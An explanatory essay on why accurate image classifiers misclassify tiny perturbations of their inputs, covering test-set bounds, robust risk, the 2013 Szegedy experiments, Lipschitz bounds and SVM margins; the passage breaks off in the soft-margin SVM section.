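# Why accurate neural networks can fail right next to their training examples

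## What test accuracy measures and what local stability asks

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of a general formula until it gives the right label for most of a large collection of pictures that people have already labeled. Since the early 2010s that formula has usually been a neural network, a stack of simple arithmetic layers with thousands to billions of adjustable weights. On some benchmarks the best networks now label new pictures almost without error. But a change that a person can hardly perceive can make them return the wrong label, a defect that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An adversarial example is a misclassified input, found by a search, that is very close to a correctly classified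 one.

A network can be highly accurate and still fragile in this way because accuracy and stability cover different inputs. Accuracy is an average over the pictures that occur naturally, while stability near a picture requires the network's answer to hold at every point around it, including points that would never occur naturally.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three if the pixel is in colour. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A classifier divides that space into regions, with one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where the label changes. A neural network scores every label and returns the one with the highest score, so its decision boundary lies where the top two scores tie.

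Three image collections recur in this literature. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The competition version of ImageNet holds over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects published results, and the best ordinary accuracy among them is 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

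### What a test set establishes

Researchers divide such a collection before training starts. The algorithm fits the network to the training set, and the test set stays out of use until the weights are final. The usual idealisation is that every labelled picture in both sets is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Write x for a picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The risk, or true error rate, is then

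R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y),

the probability that f mislabels a fresh draw. Test accuracy, the share of test pictures that f labels correctly, is an estimate of 1 − R(f). Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, objects to the habit of quoting that share alone, since it is an empirical average and needs a statement of its uncertainty alongside it.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. It limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Score each test picture 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so that the average score is the measured error. With n test pictures, and with probability at least 1 − α, the measured error and the true error differ by no more than

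√( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) presents this quantity as the hold-out bound. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test pictures. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so the logarithm is ln 40, about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that scores 95.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set therefore has a true accuracy between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%, at 95% confidence. With the 50,000 labelled pictures that usually serve as ImageNet's test set, the allowance would be 0.6 points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million pictures.

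That formula includes neither the number of pixels nor the number of weights, so a modest test set can check an enormous network. This is a large part of why the field trusts test accuracy as much as it does. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds only if the model is fixed first and the test examples are drawn afterwards, independently. Training pictures fail this condition because the weights already depend on them, so Gorriz treats error on the training sample as optimistically biased until a correction is added.

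Even when every condition holds, the inequality bounds a share of the distribution and gives no information about any particular neighbourhood. A test photograph altered by a carefully chosen pattern of tiny changes is not a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the photographs, and regions of such altered pictures may have so little probability that 10,000 draws never land in one.

### Asking about every nearby point

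Two measures of distance are standard for defining "nearby." The L2 distance is the straight-line length of a change, found by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The two can rank the same change very differently. On CIFAR-10, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a common limit is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Bunzel lists 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as the settings for the CIFAR-10 leaderboards, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Both measures only roughly approximate what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in either distance, though few viewers would spot it.

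A classifier is locally stable at x, out to a distance ε, if it returns the same label for every input within ε of x. Stability in this sense has nothing to do with being right. A function that answers "truck" to everything is perfectly stable everywhere. Robust accuracy joins the two requirements: it is the share of test examples for which the classifier is correct at the example and at every point within ε of it. The matching error rate is the robust risk,

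R_ε(f) = P(there is a change δ, of length at most ε, with f(x + δ) ≠ y).

R(f) can never exceed R_ε(f), because the allowed changes include a change of length zero, so any picture that f gets wrong unchanged also counts towards the robust risk. Raising ε allows more changes, so it cannot lower R_ε(f).

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for classifiers with two labels, robust risk equals ordinary risk plus boundary error. Boundary error is the probability of drawing an example that the classifier labels correctly but that lies within ε of its decision boundary. If two classifiers have the same test accuracy, any difference in their robust accuracy therefore comes from how often correctly labelled examples lie within ε of the boundary.

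The same paper gives a small example in which the two goals conflict. Inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on consecutive stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has an ordinary error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because an allowed perturbation can always move an input into the neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures, so it does better on the robust one. The goals conflict because the definition of robust risk holds the label of x fixed across the whole ball around it, while the true label changes inside the ball. Work on images assumes that this does not happen at the distances used. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this premise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and few people would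 dispute it for changes of 8/255 per pixel.

Robust risk is still partly an average, because it takes the worst case for each picture but averages over pictures drawn from the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still applies. If someone could determine, for each of 10,000 test pictures, whether any allowed change defeats the classifier, the share of pictures with such a change would estimate robust risk to within the same 1.4 points. However, this is hard to determine for even one picture.

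### Equal accuracy, different neighbourhoods

A one-dimensional example shows that the two risks can be nearly unrelated. Inputs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but this time every input has the same correct label.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each of length 0.000001, and right everywhere else. Call it the scattered classifier. Its errors cover 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 of the line, so its true accuracy is 99.9%. But the centres of the bad intervals are 0.001 apart, so no point on the line is more than about 0.0005 from one of them.

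A block classifier is wrong on a single interval of length 0.001, say from 0.500 to 0.501, so its accuracy is also 99.9%. The points within 0.0005 of an error are the block itself and a strip of 0.0005 on either side, which together make up 0.002 of the line, or 0.2%.

Random-perturbation accuracy is the share of randomly perturbed copies of an input that the classifier labels correctly, averaged here over all inputs. For the scattered classifier, the window extending 0.0005 to either side of almost any point is 0.001 wide and contains errors with a total width of 0.000001, so a random perturbation lands on an error one time in a thousand. For the block classifier, most windows contain no error and a few contain a lot, but the average is also one in a thousand.

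| | Scattered errors | One block of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (expected) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random-perturbation accuracy, nudges up to 0.0005 | about 99.9% | about 99.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0001 | 79.9% | 99.88% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0% | 99.8% |

A test set of 10,000 random points would turn up about ten errors for each classifier, and the count of errors has exactly the same probability distribution in both cases. No quantity of test points would separate them by accuracy. (Someone who looked at *where* the ten errors fell would notice at once that one set was bunched together, but an accuracy figure throws that information away.)

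The limiting case of the scattered classifier appears in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which uses a rule that errs only on rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). A real number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so the rule passes every random test. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point, so the rule's robust accuracy is zero at any positive distance. The paper then raises the question of why a trained network would have such an odd decision rule. The same objection applies to the interval example, which shows that accuracy and local stability are logically separate, but not whether the errors of real networks are arranged in a similar way.

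### Random changes and worst-case changes

Measurements on real networks show the separation between test accuracy and local stability. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered test pictures, randomly perturbed copies and copies altered by a deliberate search. They made the random copies with 100 uniform draws per picture, within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The search was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error and pulls the result back inside the permitted distance.

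On CIFAR-10 the network was right on 94.38% of the clean pictures, 91.31% of the random copies and 1.25% of the copies produced by the search. On MNIST the three figures were 99.37%, 98.82% and 0.01%. The 0.01% is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a search can miss errors, but a better search could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Robey and colleagues also found that for 79.17% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, at least 99% of random changes left the answer correct. Most of those neighbourhoods were therefore almost entirely free of error by volume, yet the search found an error in nearly every one. More sampling would not have closed the gap, because random-perturbation accuracy and robust accuracy measure different things. If 10,000 random changes to one picture all leave the label correct, one can conclude with 95% confidence that errors fill less than about 0.03% of the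 neighbourhood, but not that there are none. Random-perturbation accuracy is useful where the threat is sensor noise rather than an opponent, and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for it under the name probabilistic robustness.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors can be close to an image yet hard to hit at random, even when they lie beyond a single flat boundary rather than in many tiny pockets. Ford and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a copy crosses it, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many dimensions there are. A Gaussian quantity exceeds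 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be about 0.23 from the original picture. But all 3,072 coordinates contribute to the total length of the noise, which is typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than twenty times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

If the noise is shrunk until its typical length is also 0.23, the boundary lies about 55 standard deviations away, and random sampling would practically never cross it. A change of the same length aimed directly at the boundary still reaches it. The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) also derives bounds for nonlinear classifiers, and reports that state-of-the-art networks tolerate random noise larger than worst-case changes by a factor typically on the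 order of the square root of the input dimension.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary model applies to them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error. For most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two were related roughly as a flat boundary would predict. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as far away as the error rates in noise suggest, and that the boundary need not behave strangely to produce them. This is good evidence about where nearby errors lie, but it does less to explain why a network that labels clean images so well has a boundary that close to them.

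### Margins, and how steeply a score can fall

The word "margin" refers to several quantities. The input margin of an example is the distance from it to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, which is exactly how far local stability extends around the example. The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

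A large output margin does not by itself imply a large input margin. Multiplying every score in a network by 1,000 makes all the output margins 1,000 times larger but leaves the boundary, and therefore every input margin, unchanged. Theorists who study training therefore first scale the network's weights to a fixed length. The parameter-space margin is the smallest output margin on the training set after that scaling. It makes networks comparable, but its definition does not involve distances between pictures. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is trained to maximise a margin, which for a linear one is the input margin on the training set.

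The Lipschitz constant of a function relates a difference in scores to a distance between pictures. It is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L × r. Suppose the output margin at x is m and, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L. To change the label, a perturbation must reduce the margin from m to zero. Over a distance r the margin can fall by at most L × r, so every point closer to x than m/L keeps its label. With m = 5 and L = 10, the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 multiplies both m and L by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same.

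The scattered classifier needs a much larger L than the block classifier. If its output margin is 1 halfway between two bad intervals, the margin must fall to zero within 0.0005, so L is at least 2,000. The block classifier can have a margin of 1 at the far left of the line with an L of 2. Both classifiers have the same test accuracy, which places no limit on L.

The ratio m/L is a certified radius, a distance within which a proof shows that the prediction cannot change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes such a proof from a failed attack, which may mean only that the search was weak. It also warns that a constant valid over the whole input space is often much too loose for a deep network, which makes the certified radius far smaller than the true input margin. An attack can overestimate that margin, because the nearest error it finds may not be the nearest one that exists.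 The true margin therefore lies between the certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds, and for a large network that interval can be wide.

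## The 2013 experiments on accurate but unstable networks

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues published measurements of how much a search had to change a picture to make a trained network misclassify it. They tested several accurate networks, and the changes were tiny, even for pictures the networks had been trained on.

### The assumption about nearby inputs

A popular explanation for the success of deep networks is that they generalise to inputs far from any training example. Photographs of the same car from the front and the side differ in almost every pixel, so they are far apart in input space, but a deep network can learn to give them the same label.

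Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this account assumes the easier case, generalisation very close to the training examples, "works as expected". As they stated the assumption, the network should give the correct class a high probability at every input within a small enough radius ε of a training picture x. Many kernel methods, which label a new input by its similarity to stored examples, rely on the same kind of smoothness. The assumption also seemed safe for pictures, since a change too small to see does not normally alter what a picture shows. The arguments of the time left it unstated, and later writers disputed whether training had ever given grounds to expect this of a network.

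### The search for the nearest wrong answer

Take a picture x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and choose a wrong label l. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 length of the change, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The condition on the label makes the problem hard because a slight change to one pixel usually leaves the label the same, so the label alone doesn't show which way to change the image.

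The 2013 method therefore replaces that condition with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the network's probability for l rises. The problem becomes

minimise c × |r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r still between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the picture. For a fixed c, an algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS performs the minimisation. It adjusts the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. At each step it computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, estimates from its recent steps how quickly those responses are changing, and picks a new r within the permitted range. If c is too high, r stays close to zero and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but r is longer than it needs to be. The minimisation therefore has to run again for many values of c.

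The original text asks for the "minimum c", which does not fit the formula as printed, because a lower c allows larger changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the rule as keeping whichever c gives the smallest distortion. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) reverses the constant's role, so that a low value favours a small change and the lowest value that works is the best. Tabacof and Valle start with a tiny constant and double it until the search succeeds, then repeatedly halve the range between a value that fails and one that succeeds.

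If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this procedure would find the shortest possible change. But a neural network's loss has many valleys, and the search can settle in one that gives a longer change than necessary. Every distance in the 2013 paper is therefore an upper bound on the true input margin.

### From no training errors to nothing but errors

For MNIST, the paper reports distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the square root of the average squared change across the 784 pixels. Multiplying this figure by √784, or 28, gives the L2 length of the change.

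The best of the MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs, one per digit. It misclassified none of its training examples and 1.54% of the test set. The search then altered the training pictures by an average distortion of 0.065, an L2 length of about 1.8, which reduced the network's accuracy on them to 0%. Turning one pixel from black to white has a length of 1, and fully flipping a little over three of the 784 pixels has a length of 1.8. The search instead made small changes across the whole picture.

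| Network | Training error | Test error | Average distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Softmax, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 100-100-10 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| 200-200-10 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

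Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused the 200-200-10 network no errors, though its typical length is 2.8, which is 1.5 times the length of the changes that caused errors every time. Noise of 0.3 caused 4.3% errors. The paper also shows digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which people can hardly read, but 51% still received the correct label. Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) mistakenly attributes the 51% to noise of 0.1, which makes the networks look far more sensitive to random changes than they were.

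The softmax classifiers in the table have no hidden layers, so each digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the boundary between any two digits is flat. The one trained with the least weight decay, a penalty on large weights, still failed at a distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the deeper networks. The effect therefore requires neither depth nor a curved boundary. Increasing the weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

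Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. When they attacked linear classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, the changes were plainly visible and looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like noise. This seems a fair objection to using the softmax rows to explain what happens on photographs, but the rows still prove that a shallow classifier can have errors as close to its examples as a deep network's.

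The same contrast between random and chosen changes appears in newer networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They found errors near a median of 91.88% of training pictures and 89.96% of test pictures, so training on a picture did essentially nothing to prevent errors near it. They also attacked ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, and succeeded on 94.2% of images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to ten times as large as the successful attack, and at least one random change altered the label for only 2.5% of the images.

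### Photographs

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Over 64 photographs the average distortion was 0.0065, a tenth of the MNIST figure and less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The altered photographs in their illustration look unchanged, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The search also worked on a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, trained on frames from YouTube videos. They reported finding a close adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

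Measured as an L2 length, the AlexNet change is at least as large as the MNIST one. AlexNet takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Multiplying the root-mean-square change per number, 0.0065, by the square root of 150,528, about 388, gives an L2 length of about 2.5. A viewer cannot see the change because it is spread over about 190 times as many numbers as in an MNIST image.

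Sixty-four photographs are a small sample, but later experiments produced distortions of the same order of magnitude. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions. Their attacks typically succeeded at mean squared errors of 0.000001 to 0.0001, which is a distortion of 0.001 to 0.01 per pixel value, a range that includes AlexNet's 0.0065. They made the smaller pictures by shrinking the larger ones, which kept the content the same, and found that attacks needed less distortion per pixel at higher resolutions.

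### Errors shared between networks

To test whether the errors were specific to one set of weights, Szegedy and colleagues showed each MNIST network the altered training pictures they had made for the others. The 100-100-10 network, which made no errors on the unaltered training set, mislabelled 20.3% of the pictures made for the 200-200-10 network. The 200-200-10 network mislabelled only 6.6% of those made for the 100-100-10 network. The autoencoder, whose hidden layer had first learned to reconstruct its input, was the most resistant. It mislabelled 2% of the pictures made for the 100-100-10 network and 2.7% of those made for the 200-200-10 network.

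They then split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each, and altered the test digits so that the first network misclassified them. With an average distortion of 0.062, the altered digits raised the second network's error only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they enlarged each change to a distortion of 0.1 in the same direction, the error rose to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size gave an error of 2.7%. So two networks with no training images in common were vulnerable to changes in similar directions, although the second network's boundary was usually a little farther from the original digits.

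This result is strong evidence that the networks had not simply overfitted their own training sets. It also suggested that adversarial examples could serve as extra training data. A 100-100-10 network trained with a constantly refreshed pool of them reached a test error below 1.2%, against about 1.6% with weight decay alone. The reported improvement was in ordinary accuracy, and it appeared only when the outputs of the network's layers were perturbed and the layers above were trained on the results.

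### A Lipschitz bound for AlexNet

The search found errors near particular pictures. Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change, to see whether a network's structure allows such instability.

A network applies its layers one after another. If layer k can lengthen a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L_k, the whole network can lengthen it by at most the product

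L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a table of weights, add constants, and replace negative results with zero. Adding the same constants to two inputs does not change the difference between them, and replacing negatives with zero cannot increase it. So a layer can increase the difference by at most the greatest factor by which its weight table can stretch any input, called the table's largest singular value. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, cannot increase the difference either.

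The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow. No single bound is large, but their product is about 790,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that AlexNet scored the correct class 10 points above any other. Dividing 10 by 790,000 gives a certified radius of roughly 0.00001. The search found changes of length 2.5 that caused errors. The true margin could be almost anywhere between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of about 200,000.

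The product is so large because it describes a worst case, in which some input activates all the relevant units and the direction each layer stretches most is exactly the direction the next layer stretches most. Such an input may not exist. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small enough bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that a network has them. Shalizi found the analysis unpersuasive for a related reason, that a Lipschitz constant describes a function over its whole domain and the failures are local. The large bound is better read as the lack of a guarantee than as the cause of the failures. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising the bounds during training, and later researchers built networks with bounds small enough to serve as proofs.

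### The guess that errors are rare but dense

In the paper's discussion, Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well can be confused by pictures that look the same as ordinary ones. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, and so hardly ever turn up in a test set, but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", and so lie near virtually every test picture. They said that they did not know how often such examples occur.

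The guess that the errors form a dense set cannot be literally true, because a dense set has members arbitrarily close to every point, and the paper's own Lipschitz bound rules that out. If the correct class leads at x by any positive amount and the Lipschitz constant L is finite, then some small ball around x contains no errors. For AlexNet, the ball that the bound guarantees is extremely small. The errors could still lie in separate pockets so numerous that one is close to every image.

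Two of the original authors rejected even that picture within a year. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the score rises by 3.9. If all the weights have that same size, random moves of 0.1 up or down mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.14.

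They supported this by moving a picture steadily along one such direction and recording the scores. The wrong label held over a long unbroken stretch, "not in fine pockets". They also thought that pockets would make it hard to explain why networks share errors, because separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places. A single step of 0.25 per pixel, with no search, gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST and a deeper network 89.4%. But these steps have an L2 length of about 7, nearly four times the average that the 2013 search needed, so their success does not show that the nearest errors are also part of a broad region.

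Tabacof and Valle added noise to adversarial images, 125 at a time, and checked whether the wrong label survived. They needed considerably stronger noise to escape the region of wrong labels completely than the change that had led into it. The adversarial images were therefore not isolated points, although the labels around them were less stable than those around the original images.

Ford and colleagues apply a theorem about how a classifier's errors can be arranged around an image. For a given error rate on Gaussian-noised copies of the image, the errors are farthest from the typical noisy copy when they form a single region behind a flat boundary, and closer when they are scattered in pockets. In five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the measured distances were close to that maximum. In two-dimensional slices of the input space, an error found by random noise and one found by attack also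 belonged to the same connected region. An attack could miss a very small pocket, so these results do not rule pockets out, but pockets are not needed to explain the nearby errors. A flat boundary is also consistent with the 2013 noise results. If it lies 1.8 from a digit, it is 18 standard deviations away for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so random copies would practically never cross it.

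The linear explanation has its own problems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight-line pieces that make up a network's function and found more changes of piece along the attack direction than along a random one, where the linear explanation predicts none. Tanay and Griffin objected that a linear classifier's ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so high dimension alone should not make a small change more powerful. When they enlarged the MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. This result conflicts with the trend Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found for deep networks, and may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of classifier.

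Their alternative is a boundary that separates the classes correctly but is tilted until it almost lies along the data. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The rule "the first number is positive" has a boundary 1 away from every picture. The rule "the first number plus ten times the second is positive" gives every picture the same label, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away. Both rules have the same test accuracy because no natural picture varies in the second number. Unlike the pockets, this arrangement needs only one flat boundary, and it could plausibly arise because training may put weight on directions in which the data barely vary.

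The idea of countless separate regions has nevertheless come back. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes how adding a single pattern of changes to more than a hundred different photographs made a network give each one its own label, chosen in advance. A simple model based on how many photographs one pattern can affect this way gives an estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ distinct class regions around every image. Nobody has counted the regions, so this figure depends on the model.

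Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in roughly 20 at most by the same kinds of estimate. They infer that each class region fills so much of the input space that any image lies close to all of them. Consistent with this, the more robust of the 18 networks they compared had lower-dimensional regions. But the region on one side of a flat boundary also has full dimension, so the measurement is consistent with either a few broad regions or many pockets.

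Only part of the 2013 guess has lasted, namely that the errors are rare among natural pictures but close to nearly all of them. Neither property requires the errors to lie in pockets, and *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that, in one high-dimensional setting, even a small error rate puts an error near most points. Researchers have not settled why trained networks end up this way on real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes occupy far too little of the input space for the general impossibility theorems to apply, but left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

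## What a support vector machine guarantees around its training points

Training the 2013 networks meant improving their scores on the training pictures, without directly increasing the distance from those pictures to the decision boundary. A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to make that distance large. In its simplest form, it is a linear classifier for two classes that places its flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. It therefore has a proved radius of local stability around every training example. The short proof depends on assumptions about the data, the measure of distance and the space in which the boundary is flat.

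### The widest gap between two classes

Give each training example x_i a label y_i, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes the score

g(x) = w·x + b

and returns its sign. Here w holds one weight for each input number, w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The product y_i × g(x_i) is positive exactly when the classifier is right about x_i, so it serves as the output margin.

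Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was. The hard-margin SVM removes this freedom by requiring an output margin of at least 1 on every training example. Among the classifiers that qualify, it takes the one with the shortest w:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Adding a change δ to a training example changes the score by w·δ, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ in size. The output margin therefore stays at or above 1 − ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. This bound is positive whenever the L2 length of δ is less than 1/‖w‖, so no change that small can flip the predicted label of any training example.

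No linear separator that labels every training example correctly can be farther from its nearest example than the SVM is. Suppose another such separator lies at a distance r from its nearest example. The distance from a point x to a flat boundary is |g(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector, so rescaling this separator until its smallest output margin is 1 gives it a weight vector of length 1/r. It then meets the SVM's requirement. Since the SVM's weight vector w is the shortest that does, 1/r is at least ‖w‖, and r is at most 1/‖w‖.

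The radius 1/‖w‖ is the certified radius m/L with m = 1 and L = ‖w‖. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so ‖w‖ is its exact Lipschitz constant, and |g(x)|/‖w‖ is the exact input margin of any point x. For AlexNet, the bound on L was so loose that the certified radius was of little use.

With one positive example at (1, 1) and one negative example at (−1, −1), the requirements are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1, which together imply w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest w that satisfies this has equal components, so w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. Its length is about 0.71, which gives an L2 radius of 1/0.71, or about 1.41. This matches the distance from (1, 1) to the nearest boundary point, the origin, which is √2. Reaching the origin means changing each coordinate by 1, so the L-infinity radius is 1.

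A vertical boundary, with w = (1, 0), also labels both examples correctly, but it passes within an L2 distance of 1 of each. Accuracy on the two points cannot distinguish the two rules, whereas the SVM's objective does. (On separable data, gradient descent on an ordinary linear classifier tends towards the SVM's boundary too.)

### How small the largest margin can be

The guarantee directly covers only training examples. A test picture can fall inside the gap between the classes or on the wrong side of it. If it lies within a distance d < 1/‖w‖ of a training example with the same label, the SVM labels it correctly and its distance to the boundary is at least 1/‖w‖ − d. The theorem gives no guarantee for other test pictures. Their exact distance to the boundary can still be computed as |g(x)|/‖w‖, but it doesn't show whether the SVM labeled them correctly.

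The largest available margin may be tiny even for training examples, because the examples closest to the other class determine it. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on synthetic pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 5,000 pictures in each class. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to give the left half no weight and to weight the right half evenly. Turning a black half white changes 5,000 pixels by 1, an L2 distance of about 71, so the boundary lies about 35 from every picture. Pictures on the boundary have a grey right half, and a person would also place them between the classes.

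They then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise and kept the labels. No rule can predict those labels, so the lowest achievable error on new pictures is 2.5%. The hard-margin SVM still had to classify all 10,000 training pictures correctly, and it did. The 500 noise pictures differ from one another in 5,000 right-half pixels, so the weights have enough freedom to give each picture the score its label requires.

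To do this, the boundary had to turn. The natural reference is the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares a picture with the average picture of each class and picks the closer one. The hard-margin boundary stood at 0.97 of a right angle to that reference, or about 87 degrees. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* gives a formula for the effect. With equal numbers in each class, the average distance from the training pictures to the boundary is

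½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two boundaries. The class averages here are about 67 apart, so a turn of 87 degrees reduces the average distance from about 34 to about 1.6. The SVM mislabels no training picture, so its smallest distance cannot exceed that average. The widest gap that exists on these data therefore leaves some pictures within 1.6 of the boundary, a change of about 0.016 per pixel, or four steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Tanay and Griffin found that the changes that cross it are barely visible and look like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

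The soft-margin SVM avoids this by giving up on some points. It allows each example a shortfall ξ_i, and minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the ξ_i), subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

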